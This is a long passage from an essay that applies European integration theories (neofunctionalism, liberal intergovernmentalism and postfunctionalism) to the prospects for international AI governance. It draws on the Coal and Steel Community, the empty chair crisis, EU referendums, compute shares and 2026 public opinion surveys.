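Governments negotiating over AI can draw on seventy years of European experience when drafting their agreements. One option is to include an expiry date, as the coal and steel treaty did. Alter and Steinberg argue that governments were willing to give the Commission extraordinary powers over steel in 1981 partly because the treaty would expire in 2002, so the powers could not keep growing. An expiry date may therefore make governments more willing to give a new AI body authority at the outset, while making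 later spillover less likely. A narrow mandate can also make spillover less likely. The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, which makes it harder for the panel to turn a finding into a demand for powers.

### How candidate AI tasks compare

Haas drew these conditions from customs unions and heavy industry, so applying them to AI requires inference. They still distinguish quite clearly between the candidate tasks.

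Common tests for AI models are specific enough, but whether they affect anyone's livelihood depends on how governments use the results. If governments only publish the scores, the tests could end up like Haas's road signs. If a model has to pass before its developer can sell it in several countries, a great deal of money depends on the tests, and each government has a reason to care how the others run them. The body that writes the tests would also find it hard to finish its task with its original powers. A test result is of little use unless the model on sale is the one that passed, and a body that only writes tests cannot check this.

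Market access rules are the closest AI equivalent of the common market, which Haas thought more likely than defence cooperation to lead to further integration. A rule that a model approved in one member state may be sold in all of them is narrow, and businesses would care about it from the start. Common liability rules, which settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, reach further into national law, so they are harder to agree on. Once they existed, courts in different countries would interpret them differently, and companies and insurers facing contradictory judgments would have reason to ask for a common court.

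Incident reporting is easy to start and easy to leave unchanged, because a small office can collect reports and circulate warnings without new powers. Pressure to expand the office's powers might arise if developers that reported honestly looked more dangerous than rivals that kept quiet, because the honest developers would then want reporting to be legally required and enforced. Otherwise, the likely outcome is encapsulation, in which a body keeps its narrow task and gains no further authority.

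A register of who owns advanced AI chips, and where the chips are, has the opposite problem. It could hardly work without extra powers, since owners can move or hide chips and a register that nobody checks would soon be wrong. The functional pressure to add those powers would be intense, but the chip makers and data centre owners who would bear the cost have little reason to lobby for inspections. Security agencies would be the main users of the register, so the task resembles the defence cooperation that Haas expected to expand little. Companies might accept a common register if it replaced a tangle of national export controls. Without a commercial gain like that, governments would have to build the system for security reasons, which neofunctionalism does little to explain.

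### From shared tests to inspection to adjudication

Suppose ten governments agree to recognise one another's results on a common set of safety tests, so that a model that passes in one country can be sold in all ten. The Paris Call already promises a common framework for evaluation, but it does not link the results to market access. Developers that sell in many countries would be the first to ask for that link, because one test is cheaper than ten. Governments with little expertise of their own would also gain, because they could rely on laboratories abroad. The process could end here if the tests remained voluntary, or if the ten markets together were too small for a leading developer to care about losing them.

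Someone would eventually suspect cheating. A developer might submit one version of a model and sell another, or a national laboratory might test a company from its own country less strictly. Competitors that had gone through a strict test would complain first, and governments importing the suspect model would want proof that it was safe. The secretariat would know best how far the laboratories' results differed, and could propose inspectors with access to developers' systems. All three kinds of spillover would then be at work, because the tests would be failing, the affected companies would be lobbying and the officials would be offering a solution.

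Developers would resist inspection to protect their trade secrets and their model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. A government whose armed forces used the same models would hardly welcome foreign inspectors either. Relaxing the rule would also be easier than enforcing it, and the High Authority relaxed its pricing rule in 1954. Steel firms had to publish their prices and keep to them, but the High Authority admitted that most did not comply. It decided to let prices differ from the published ones by up to 2.5 per cent, rather than ask for stronger powers to catch violators. This allowance was called the "Monnet margin", after the High Authority's first president, Jean Monnet. Haas regarded it as flexibility, while the economist William Diebold took it as a sign that the Community could not enforce its rules. An AI secretariat facing similar non-compliance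 could let developers sell models that differed slightly from the versions tested, and the pressure for inspection would subside.

If inspectors got access, the demand for a court might come from those who had opposed them. A developer that lost ten markets because of an inspector's report would want to appeal. Its home government would want an independent judge to decide whether the report was about safety or was a pretext for shutting out a foreign competitor. Something like this happened in the Coal and Steel Community. Its Court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, and French and Italian steel producers persuaded it to strike down the Monnet margin. So many firms and governments challenged the High Authority that, as Alter and Steinberg remark, it was the only actor that anybody really held to the rules.

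Governments could still prefer to settle such disputes by negotiation, as the Council of Europe convention provides. The main obstacle to a court would be any state that is home to several leading developers. Such a state could expect to lose more often than the others, and might leave rather than accept a binding judgment. Whether a court would extend its own authority once established is a separate question.

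The prediction calls for caution because each step in this chain needs a different coalition. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the process would reach a court one time in eight. The first step probably matters most, because without a link between tests and market access, the later complainants would have no losses to complain about.

### What neofunctionalists should expect to see

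If the theory applies to AI, companies should begin to lobby for common rules, increasingly through cross-border associations. Companies' signatures on the Paris Call are weak evidence of this because the promises are voluntary. A company's request for compulsory testing, with inspectors who also visit its competitors, would be much stronger evidence. The employers Kriesberg studied show that businesses can favour a common market and still dislike the authority that supervises it.

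Neofunctionalism also predicts that secretariats will acquire tasks their founders did not plan, because members find that the original job cannot be done without them. The UN panel might move from summarising research to testing models itself, or WAICO might move from coordinating standards to checking whether members apply them. Both bodies are too new for a fair test of this prediction. The calls for binding oversight in September 2026 would be poor evidence of spillover even if they succeeded, because they came from governments and did not arise from the failure of an earlier common task.

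The theory also implies that later treaties should be stronger than earlier ones, but the European record is mixed. The Treaty of Rome was much broader than the coal and steel treaty, but Alter and Steinberg note that its institutions were weaker. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold payments from those that broke the rules. Under the Rome treaty, the Commission could only take a government to court, and the Court could only declare that the government had failed to meet its obligations. Some earlier arrangements survived, including the procedure by which national courts refer questions to the European Court. Majority voting did not become normal in much of the Community's economic business until the Single European Act, thirty years later. A second AI agreement that was broader than the first but had weaker enforcement would therefore not refute the theory, nor would a few years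 of deadlock. Hooghe and Marks describe the path that neofunctionalists expect as jagged, with an upward trend.

That latitude is also the theory's main weakness for prediction. Haas at first treated spillover as more or less automatic, and predicted that Europe would become a political community by 1970, before the Rome treaty's twelve-year transition ended. The prediction failed, and neofunctionalists had already begun to drop such claims in the early 1960s. Ruggie and colleagues acknowledge that the theory sets no timetable for interest groups to organise or for officials to propose new projects, so anyone testing it on AI has to choose a deadline. Ten years would be reasonable for a testing scheme that controls access to several large markets. If such a scheme was visibly failing after ten years and no company, insurer or official had asked for inspectors, neofunctionalism would have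 been wrong about the kind of task it should explain best.

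## Liberal intergovernmentalism and the prediction of state bargains

Neofunctionalists expect governments to strengthen a common body when it cannot finish its task without more power. Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, made the classic objection in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966). He accepted that governments might give up authority over trade or agriculture, but thought the process would stop at "high politics", meaning foreign policy, defence and the use of force.

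In economic matters, Hoffmann argued, a government can accept an occasional unwelcome decision because it expects to gain overall in the long run. On a vital issue, gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss, so governments would rather rely on themselves than trust a common procedure whose results they cannot foresee. Vagueness about the final goal also stops being useful on such issues. The six members of the European Economic Community could cut tariffs without agreeing on what a united Europe was for, but they could not conduct a common foreign policy without such agreement.

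Supporters of Jean Monnet's method assumed that integration could take over national sovereignty piece by piece. Hoffmann replied that sovereignty has a core, and that governments would grow more watchful as they lost the parts around it. He also thought that common institutions suited small states better than large ones, because small states have fewer ambitions in high politics and do badly when they bargain alone with bigger neighbours. If he was right, the United States and China would be the hardest states to bring into a binding AI institution.

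### The empty chair crisis

Hoffmann's main evidence was the French boycott of the Council, which had ended months before he published. Van Middelaar recounts in *Spanning the River* (2008) that the quarrel began with a package the Commission proposed in March 1965. Under this proposal, the Community would pay farmers from a common fund, import duties would go into its own budget, and the European Parliament would gain a decisive voice in spending the money. France wanted the farm fund and objected to the rest. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands refused to settle the farm fund without the other two parts. The deadline passed at midnight on 30 June without a deal, and the boycott began.

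The farm fund was partly a pretext. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, later revealed that he and President Charles de Gaulle had discussed how to take advantage of the dispute a month before it began. According to van Middelaar, their unspoken aim was to stop the move to majority voting.

The other five governments kept meeting as the Council and signed a secret declaration that the treaty must not change. French farmers put de Gaulle under more direct pressure. The largest farmers' federation, with five million members, feared for its subsidies and called for a vote against him in the presidential election that December. He had expected to win outright, but took only 44 per cent in the first round. Before winning the second round, he signalled that France would resume negotiations.

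Official accounts of the Luxembourg Compromise differ because its text only records a disagreement among the six governments. France held that when very important interests were at stake, discussion must continue until everyone agreed, but the other five would not accept a veto. Danescu (2013) points out in *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* that nobody defined a vital interest or named an arbiter. Each government therefore judged for itself, and governments went on to block decisions even on minor matters.

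The crisis supports Hoffmann in one important respect. The Commission's package was a clear attempt at cultivated spillover, and one large state defeated it. But Hoffmann also predicted that arrangements halfway between cooperation and federation "must either snowball or roll back", and the Community did neither for the next twenty years. Van Middelaar even thinks the crisis strengthened the Community, because five governments had defended the treaty without France and all six then entered the period of majority voting together.

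Historians still disagree about whether high politics caused the boycott. Andrew Moravcsik, Hoffmann's main opponent on this question, believes that de Gaulle was mainly protecting French farm exports and subsidies, which a majority of other states could have voted away. Some evidence supports this view. In December 1957, before de Gaulle took office, French officials had already begun to study ways of keeping a veto, and France never threatened to leave the customs union during the boycott. The evidence against it includes an internal French analysis of January 1965, which found that majority voting was unlikely to harm any vital French interest.

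Hoffmann (2000), in *Comment on Moravcsik*, answered that de Gaulle valued economic strength as a means to national power, and that in 1965 he was quite willing to antagonise the farmers. Hoffmann also thought de Gaulle achieved his aims of delaying majority voting and weakening the Commission. Ludlow (1999), in *Challenging French Leadership in Europe*, argues that West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands used the farm talks to challenge French leadership of the Community, which left de Gaulle little choice but to escalate. On his account, neither farm exports nor constitutional principle alone explains the escalation.

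Opinion seems to have moved towards Moravcsik. In *A Comment on the Article by Andrew Moravcsik* (2000), the historian Alan Milward agreed with him about the empty chair, but noted that scholars of de Gaulle's foreign policy had rejected his general interpretation almost unanimously. Twelve years later, in *The New Revisionism*, Moravcsik reported that most now accepted it, though he was not a neutral judge. Commerce explains France's return better than its departure. The disagreement matters for AI because, on Hoffmann's view, a government that sees AI as a source of national power will not give up control of it, whatever it is offered in return, whereas on Moravcsik's view even a nationalist government may do so if important domestic groups gain enough.

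### Moravcsik's three steps

Moravcsik defended liberal intergovernmentalism in his 1998 book *The Choice for Europe*, attributing the broad course of integration since 1955 to commercial advantage, the bargaining power of important governments and the need to make promises credible. In *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, Jupille and Parsons (2022) quote this claim and question how many scholars have held it, even though the theory has been the standard reference point for three decades. Moravcsik (2018) restates the theory in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* as three steps, each with its own explanation.

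Governments first form their preferences at home. Companies and other groups press for policies that would benefit them, and ministers weigh these demands against budgets, regulation and other public goals. Moravcsik's example is the common agricultural policy. French farm groups preferred national subsidies and privileged access to foreign markets. But France could not afford the cost of growing surpluses, so de Gaulle overrode the farm groups and set aside his own dislike of supranational institutions to get a protected export market in West Germany.

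Governments then bargain under asymmetrical interdependence, meaning that those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Moravcsik uses the Nash bargaining model, in which each side compares the agreement with what it would have without one. If the two sides can divide the benefits freely, each gets the value of its alternative plus half of what the agreement adds.

Suppose a deal is worth 12 in total, and that without it state A would have 6 and state B would have 2. The deal adds 4, and if the states split that gain equally, A ends up with 8 and B with 4. If A then finds an alternative worth 8, the same deal adds only 2, and the split becomes 9 to 3. State A has improved its terms without offering anything more. If the two alternatives are together worth more than 12, no split can give both states as much as they would have without a deal.

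Hooghe and Marks describe the typical bargain as a lowest common denominator, meaning terms that go no further than the least willing state would accept without payment. Moravcsik abandoned that view in his book because other governments can pay a reluctant state to go further. He also argues that small states can have bargaining power, either because they have little to gain on an issue or because a domestic group can block the deal.

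The last step is to choose institutions. Whether governments should accept the risks of delegation depends on the problem they face. Some agreements, such as a common technical standard, mainly require coordination. Once everyone uses the standard, nobody gains much by breaking it, so governments need little more than a forum and reliable information. In other agreements, such as a ban on industrial subsidies, each state would do best if it cheated while the rest complied. Governments will then doubt one another's promises unless somebody independent can monitor and judge compliance. They should delegate only the authority needed to make those promises believable, because any more would add risk without this benefit.

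Contrary to Hoffmann's argument, Moravcsik expects some of the strongest institutions in sensitive fields such as farm and monetary policy, where the joint gains and the temptation to cheat are both large.

In 2018 he softened the third step, writing that his earlier work had exaggerated how far governments must delegate to solve such problems. European governments often rely on informal norms and on councils of their own ministers, and compliance remains high. They seldom use their right to outvote one another. When a government claims that a proposal would cause it serious trouble at home, the Council's president is supposed to check that the claim is genuine, and the others then look for a compromise. Governments therefore delegate no more than the temptation to cheat requires, and may delegate much less.

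### The dispute over the Single European Act

The Single European Act of 1986 revived majority voting, and both schools claim it as evidence. The American political scientists Wayne Sandholtz and John Zysman argued in 1989 that the Commission had led the way in alliance with large European companies, which were worried about American and Japanese competition. The Commission drew up the programme for completing the internal market, and industrialists campaigned for it. This shows that officials and companies were active early, but not that the governments would have acted differently without them.

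Moravcsik (1991), in *Negotiating the Single European Act*, attributed the Act to bargains among Britain, France and West Germany instead. The three governments' economic policies converged after 1983, when the French socialists gave up trying to spend their way out of recession. France and West Germany could also threaten to go ahead without Britain. His explanation fits the timing well, because the Commission had wanted a complete common market for decades and got its treaty only after France changed course.

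Moravcsik also distrusted the method behind the rival account. In *A New Statecraft?* (1998) he complained that studies crediting international officials with decisive influence tended to be anecdotal and lacked controls. In his view, officials had decisive influence only if they supplied information, expertise or legitimacy that governments lacked and could not have found elsewhere.

Yet he allows that the Act may be an exception, the only major European bargain before 1992 in which the Commission's initiative made an important difference. The negotiations covered agriculture, services and border controls, and national ministries struggled to coordinate such a wide range of proposals. AI likewise concerns trade, defence, justice and science ministries. If these ministries cannot agree on a national position, an international secretariat with a worked-out plan could have more influence than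 liberal intergovernmentalists usually expect.

Neofunctionalists also reply that earlier integration had already changed what the bargaining governments wanted. Hooghe and Marks explain that past decisions narrow later options, because reversing them would waste what people have invested. In 1983 France could have left the European Monetary System, which linked members' exchange rates, but it changed its economic policy and stayed. The convergence that Moravcsik treats as a cause of the Act was therefore partly a product of earlier integration. The farmers who opposed de Gaulle in 1965 fit the same pattern, since they were defending money they expected from the Community.

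This reply is compatible with Moravcsik's account of bargaining but makes the account unreliable over long periods, because preferences change. The reply matters little for AI at first, since no common institution has yet existed long enough to change what the major states want. Liberal intergovernmentalism should therefore be most useful for predicting a first serious AI agreement, and neofunctionalism should become more useful with each later agreement.

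### What states would lose without an AI agreement

Moravcsik developed his theory for Europe, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. The theory also requires knowing the least that each government would accept, which governments rarely publish. The distribution of compute gives a rough idea of which countries can manage alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of compute in late 2025, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, while China had 231,000 and the other six G7 members together had 79,000. These estimates are a year old and the industry is growing fast, but an American lead of nearly five to one over China is unlikely to have disappeared.

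The United States would lose least if negotiations failed. Its developers can train leading models at home and mainly need foreign customers. A single set of foreign rules would make selling cheaper, but the companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not. The security agencies have reason to control who can use the strongest models and to keep foreign inspectors away from the laboratories that build them. An agreement that opened markets and left testing to national authorities could satisfy both groups. Washington would accept limits on its own developers only in exchange for something it cannot obtain alone, most obviously Chinese restraint.

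China needs an agreement more, but not desperately, because it has capable developers and a large home market. Its companies would probably gain from easier access to advanced chips and from more foreign customers, and its ministries want influence over standards. China can already pursue customers and influence over standards through WAICO, without the United States, which improves its alternative to a wider treaty. But WAICO offers no assurance about what American laboratories are building, which the Chinese government could get only from Washington.

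The EU has more bargaining power than its share of compute suggests. Moravcsik counts a large domestic market as a source of such power, and American developers want to sell in Europe. European regulators can require companies to follow the AI Act to sell there, without any other government's permission. European businesses that depend on American models are in a much weaker position, because their governments cannot guarantee reliable access to those models.

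Middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea face the same difficulty and have smaller markets. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without frontier models must choose between two kinds of vulnerability. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can cut them off, copy their data or raise the price. If they hold back, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

By mid-2026 the US government had ordered restrictions on access to some of Anthropic's models over alleged security concerns. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, concluded that Europe could lose access to advanced AI "at a stroke". In June 2026 the Trump administration also issued an executive order creating a framework for the government to assess advanced models, so foreign customers now depend on American security policy as well as on the companies.

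Such an order can weaken dependent states at first, because they will accept worse terms in return for a promise of access. Later it may strengthen them by giving them a reason to develop alternatives. The cheapest alternative is to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues say that some of these models nearly match the best closed models in certain abilities after about three months, but elsewhere they put the general lag at more than six months. The shorter the lag, the less a middle power loses when negotiations fail.

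The same authors favour a more expensive alternative, in which middle powers build frontier models together. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster used for it will cost $20.6 billion. Most governments could not afford this alone, but a group of them could. In Nash's terms, the project would improve its members' bargaining position as soon as the US government believed it would succeed.

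### What the theory predicts for AI

Liberal intergovernmentalism predicts that any agreement that includes the United States will stay close to the terms Washington prefers. That probably means common technical standards, national testing and few international duties for developers, with other states receiving money or access to models in return. The prediction depends on the issue. In talks about selling AI systems in Europe, the EU could set more of the terms. If the United States and China ever negotiated mutual limits on development, neither could dictate the terms because each would need the other's restraint.

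The Council of Europe convention is consistent with this prediction, because its leeway on private companies means it requires little of the United States, which has the most important ones. The United States has still only signed the convention, not ratified it, since favourable terms can persuade one administration to sign without binding the next.

Liberal intergovernmentalism also predicts that institutions will be no stronger than needed to deter cheating. WAICO fits this prediction well. Its members can outvote China, but they have promised so little that an inspector would have little to check.

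A guarantee of access to American models would be harder to design. Washington would be tempted to break it whenever a security concern arose, and the restrictions on Anthropic's models have given other governments reason to doubt a promise alone. They should therefore ask for an independent body to rule on any interruption. The United States has little need to grant one, so its bargaining position suggests it would refuse. Strong institutions require both a serious risk of cheating and a leading state that wants the agreement enough to accept them.

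Hoffmann and Moravcsik would disagree most sharply about limits on how powerful an AI system may be. A state that secretly broke such limits could gain a large military and commercial advantage. Hoffmann would expect governments to refuse common control over something so vital. Moravcsik's theory implies that if Washington and Beijing both came to want the limits, they would need unusually intrusive monitoring, because neither would trust the other to comply without it. His later work would suggest that they might still prefer to inspect each other directly rather than create a supranational body.

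Moravcsik's theory is less reliable here than it is for market rules. He concedes that it explains less when a decision's consequences are uncertain and the people affected are scattered, because governments then face no clear pressure from society and act on beliefs or misjudgements instead. Companies that sell AI know fairly well what a licensing rule would cost them, but the benefits of preventing a catastrophe would be spread over everyone, and nobody knows how large they are.

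Until a leading state's preferences change, liberal intergovernmentalists should expect deadlock or agreements that demand little. Appeals from the UN Secretary-General or Singapore would not change this, however well designed the proposed institution. The first signs of change should appear inside the United States or China, such as large developers asking for binding international rules or security agencies deciding that national controls no longer protect the country. If the United States accepted an AI treaty with real powers while its main companies and agencies still opposed it, that would count against the theory.

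## Postfunctionalism and the effect of mass politics

In Moravcsik's account, governments listen mainly to companies, farmers and other organised groups, and ordinary voters have little influence because few of them follow negotiations over tariffs or voting weights. In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued that this was no longer true of Europe. They held that elections and referendums had turned integration into a party-political issue, that the public and the parties now decided how much authority Europe received, and that identity was central to the conflict.

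Hooghe and Marks accept that integration can bring the gains that neofunctionalists and liberal intergovernmentalists describe. They call their theory postfunctionalism because they do not assume that politics will produce those gains.

### How a technical problem becomes a national question

The process starts when states come to affect one another more than their common rules account for, as when developers release an AI model worldwide but each regulator has power only within its own jurisdiction. Some people then press for authority at a higher level.

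Governments can handle this pressure quietly, in talks with civil servants and interest groups, or the issue may enter mass politics, where newspapers, parties and social movements take it up. Hooghe and Marks think which happens depends partly on the stakes, but more on whether anyone has the means to make it a public issue. A technical treaty normally stays with specialists unless a politician thinks attacking it will win votes.

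Once voters are involved, parties can present the choice as one about who should govern the nation. People who identify exclusively with their own nation respond most strongly, and nationalist parties gain support by opposing the common authority. Mainstream parties then have less room to compromise abroad. In the two older theories, integration stalls when governments disagree, but Hooghe and Marks allow for a worse outcome, in which it goes backwards.

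They describe Europe as having moved from a "permissive consensus" to a "constraining dissensus". Under a permissive consensus, most people vaguely approve of integration or ignore it, so leaders can proceed without asking them. A constraining dissensus is open public disagreement that limits what governments can agree to. openDemocracy dates the decline of the permissive consensus to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which made a mainly economic community much more political.

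Schmitter, a neofunctionalist, predicted in 1969 that integration would become more controversial as it advanced, and that the controversy would draw people's loyalties towards the common institutions. Hooghe and Marks (2005), in *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right*, compared such expectations with two decades of evidence. Integration did become controversial, but the controversy often strengthened national loyalties instead.

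### The referendums of 2005 and 2016

On 29 May 2005, 54.7 per cent of French voters rejected the European constitutional treaty, and three days later 61.5 per cent of Dutch voters did the same. But the French parliament had voted by 730 to 66 for the amendment to the French constitution that the treaty required, and parties in favour of the treaty held about 85 per cent of the seats in the Dutch lower house. The treaty would have passed easily in both countries if parliament had decided, which is strong evidence that it matters whether parliaments or voters make the decision.

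The evidence that national identity decided these votes is weaker. In the European Commission's surveys after the referendums, only 5 per cent of French opponents mentioned a loss of sovereignty, while 31 per cent feared for jobs. Among Dutch opponents, 19 per cent mentioned sovereignty, but 32 per cent said they lacked information. Economic fears can also involve national identity, as when French campaigners warned of a "Polish plumber" who would undercut local wages. Even so, many French voters objected to the economic policy they expected from Europe, not to European authority itself.

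Brexit fits the theory better. Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum to stop voters defecting to the UK Independence Party and to quiet opponents of the EU in his own party. On 23 June 2016, 51.9 per cent voted to leave, although the EU took 43.4 per cent of British exports and supplied 53.3 per cent of imports. Immigration was the decisive issue. Hooghe and Marks observe that the two campaigns barely addressed each other's arguments. Remain campaigners warned of economic disruption and avoided mentioning European identity, while Leave campaigners talked about self-determination.

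Identity also divided voters within England. The pollster Lord Ashcroft surveyed more than 12,000 people who had voted and found that 79 per cent of those who considered themselves English and not British had chosen to leave, compared with 51 per cent of those who felt equally English and British. Hooghe and Marks report more generally that people with the most exclusive national attachment are the most likely to oppose the EU. This correlation does not prove that identity caused the vote, since age and education also divided the two sides.

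### Why integration continued anyway

The EU kept gaining powers, which suggests that a hostile public constrains governments less tightly than postfunctionalism implies. Hodson and Puetter (2019) point out that integration intensified after Maastricht, and they argue that mainstream governing parties found ways around the dissensus. When the Lisbon Treaty replaced the rejected constitution, governments ratified it through their parliaments, and only Ireland held a referendum. Irish voters rejected the treaty in June 2008, with 53.4 per cent against, then accepted it in October 2009, with 67.1 per cent in favour, after the government obtained assurances on matters such as neutrality and tax.

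Governments can also hand a contested decision to experts. Hooghe and Marks say that governments did this in the euro crisis, when they treated a dispute over who should pay as a regulatory matter for unelected bodies. The two accounts are therefore closer than they first appear. Public hostility rules out some forms of integration, particularly those that need a popular vote or openly move money between countries, and governments turn to other forms. This may hurt those governments later if voters feel cheated.

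Public attention can also increase the demand for common action. Hooghe and Marks note that people on the cosmopolitan side of Europe's cultural divide can mobilise too. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of about 22,000 people in 31 countries. Nearly two-thirds agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, up from a little over half in 2025. Global Nation, which campaigns for international cooperation, attributes the rise partly to a backlash against American trade wars and threats to other countries. The survey question used pollution as its example, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI.

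### What people want from AI regulation

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey covering 47 countries, found that 70 per cent of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary. Three in four wanted international laws, with support ranging from 60 to 86 per cent by country. But respondents could endorse several kinds of regulation at once, so we can infer little from these figures about which they would choose if national and international control conflicted.

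For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 respondents in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied at the national or international level. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choice.

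Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it was international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. International control therefore has no advantage with the public in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for a binding agreement.

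Respondents who put national sovereignty ahead of solving global problems together had essentially no preference for international rules, as postfunctionalists would expect. Two other results fit the theory less well. People on the left and right differed little over the design of AI rules, and well-educated, high-earning professionals were no keener on international regulation than everyone else. By the end of 2025, AI had apparently not yet become part of the cultural conflict that divides Europeans over the EU.

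Support for "international regulation" is not the same as support for foreign or UN authority over a national company. None of these surveys asked whether officials from abroad should be able to inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek, but trust in possible regulators gives a rough idea of how people might answer. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 per cent across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives the figure for people's own country as 55 per cent, two points above the EU's. Among Americans, 43 per cent trusted the EU and 13 per cent trusted China.

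The UN is fairly well regarded, but opinion of it in the United States is partisan. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that a median of 55 per cent have a favourable opinion of the UN. In the United States, 54 per cent do, including 76 per cent of liberals and 35 per cent of conservatives. Favourable opinion had fallen in ten countries since the previous survey, including the United States, France and South Korea.

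One American survey suggests that this distrust need not extend to every treaty. After the University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by a new international agency, 74 per cent supported it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75 per cent) and Democrats (77 per cent). But the proposal concerned a weapon that many people find frightening, and few would see a ban as a threat to the companies whose products they use at work.

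### How leaders have framed AI in 2026

President Trump has argued against international control of AI on two grounds, national sovereignty and the American lead in AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Four days later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes.

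Liberal intergovernmentalists can explain the argument about the lead, since a state that is ahead has less to gain from an agreement. They have more trouble explaining why Trump attacked a policy that some leading companies wanted. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were going to the UN to ask for oversight. By calling such oversight globalist, Trump gave his supporters a reason to oppose it whatever its terms. By early October he had instead announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

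His voters do not fully share his confidence. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 17 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, and that more thought China was ahead. People who fear falling behind may reject limits on AI, or they may want an agreement that limits China too.

Other polls show how much public support his opponents could draw on. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats thought so in late September. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give priority to human control of AI, but they disagreed about how important it was to compete with other countries. In the same month, 86 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards,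 even if this slowed development. Most voters in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead over China.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support for their bill, but voters who support an American law would not necessarily support a treaty.

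Chinese leaders present themselves as the more cooperative side. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In November, Xi again called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A UN framework would require China to give up little sovereignty, because China has a veto in the Security Council. Hooghe and Marks's theory applies less directly to China, which has no competitive elections, so its government can ratify an agreement without an opposition party campaigning against it. But the government could also cite national feeling as a reason to keep inspectors out.

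European politicians appeal to sovereignty both for and against integration. Emmanuel Macron has called for "European sovereignty" since 2017, meaning that Europeans should act together to depend less on others. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models make that argument easier to apply to AI. Nationalist parties are more likely to oppose common rules. Pew found that 43 per cent of supporters of the Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 per cent of other Germans.

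But supporters of that party, of France's National Rally and of Reform UK were also more likely than their compatriots to trust the United States to regulate AI, which suggests that they do not object to all foreign authority. Their trust probably comes partly from political sympathy with the Trump administration. A European nationalist party might therefore oppose an EU inspectorate while accepting dependence on American companies.

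### Quiet agreements and contested treaties

Postfunctionalism is a theory about Europe, but if we extend it to AI, it predicts that technical agreements will survive as long as few people notice them. Testing laboratories can adopt a common format for results, and governments can exchange incident reports, without asking voters or parliaments. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83 per cent of people did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so such agreements could still easily go unnoticed. That is probably harder for American officials now that the president attacks AI oversight at the UN.

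The quiet route cannot take governments very far. Inspectors need legal authority to enter a company's premises against its will, and courts need it to fine the company. Granting that authority usually requires a public vote in a legislature. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes too few. The convention drew heavily on American law and would have required little change, but opponents claimed that it would let the UN interfere with parents who taught their children at home. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon it just as easily.

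Publicity should make an AI treaty easier or harder to ratify depending on which description of the treaty voters accept. If they see it as a way to keep AI under human control, its supporters can appeal to a concern that both American parties share. If they see it as giving the UN or China power over American companies, conservative senators would take a risk by voting for it. An inspection clause could support either description, because it would send American inspectors into Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors into American ones. Hooghe and Marks's theory does not predict which description voters will accept. That depends on who campaigns first and hardest, and by December 2026 the best-known campaigner was Trump.

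## Security threats and powerful sponsors as causes of integration

Other scholars attribute integration to causes outside the countries that integrate, rather than to their companies, governments and voters. They point to enemies that frighten states into uniting and to powerful allies that fund or protect the union. These explanations are relevant to AI because one of the most ambitious treaty proposals so far relies on fear of a common danger.

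### War, markets and the federal bargain

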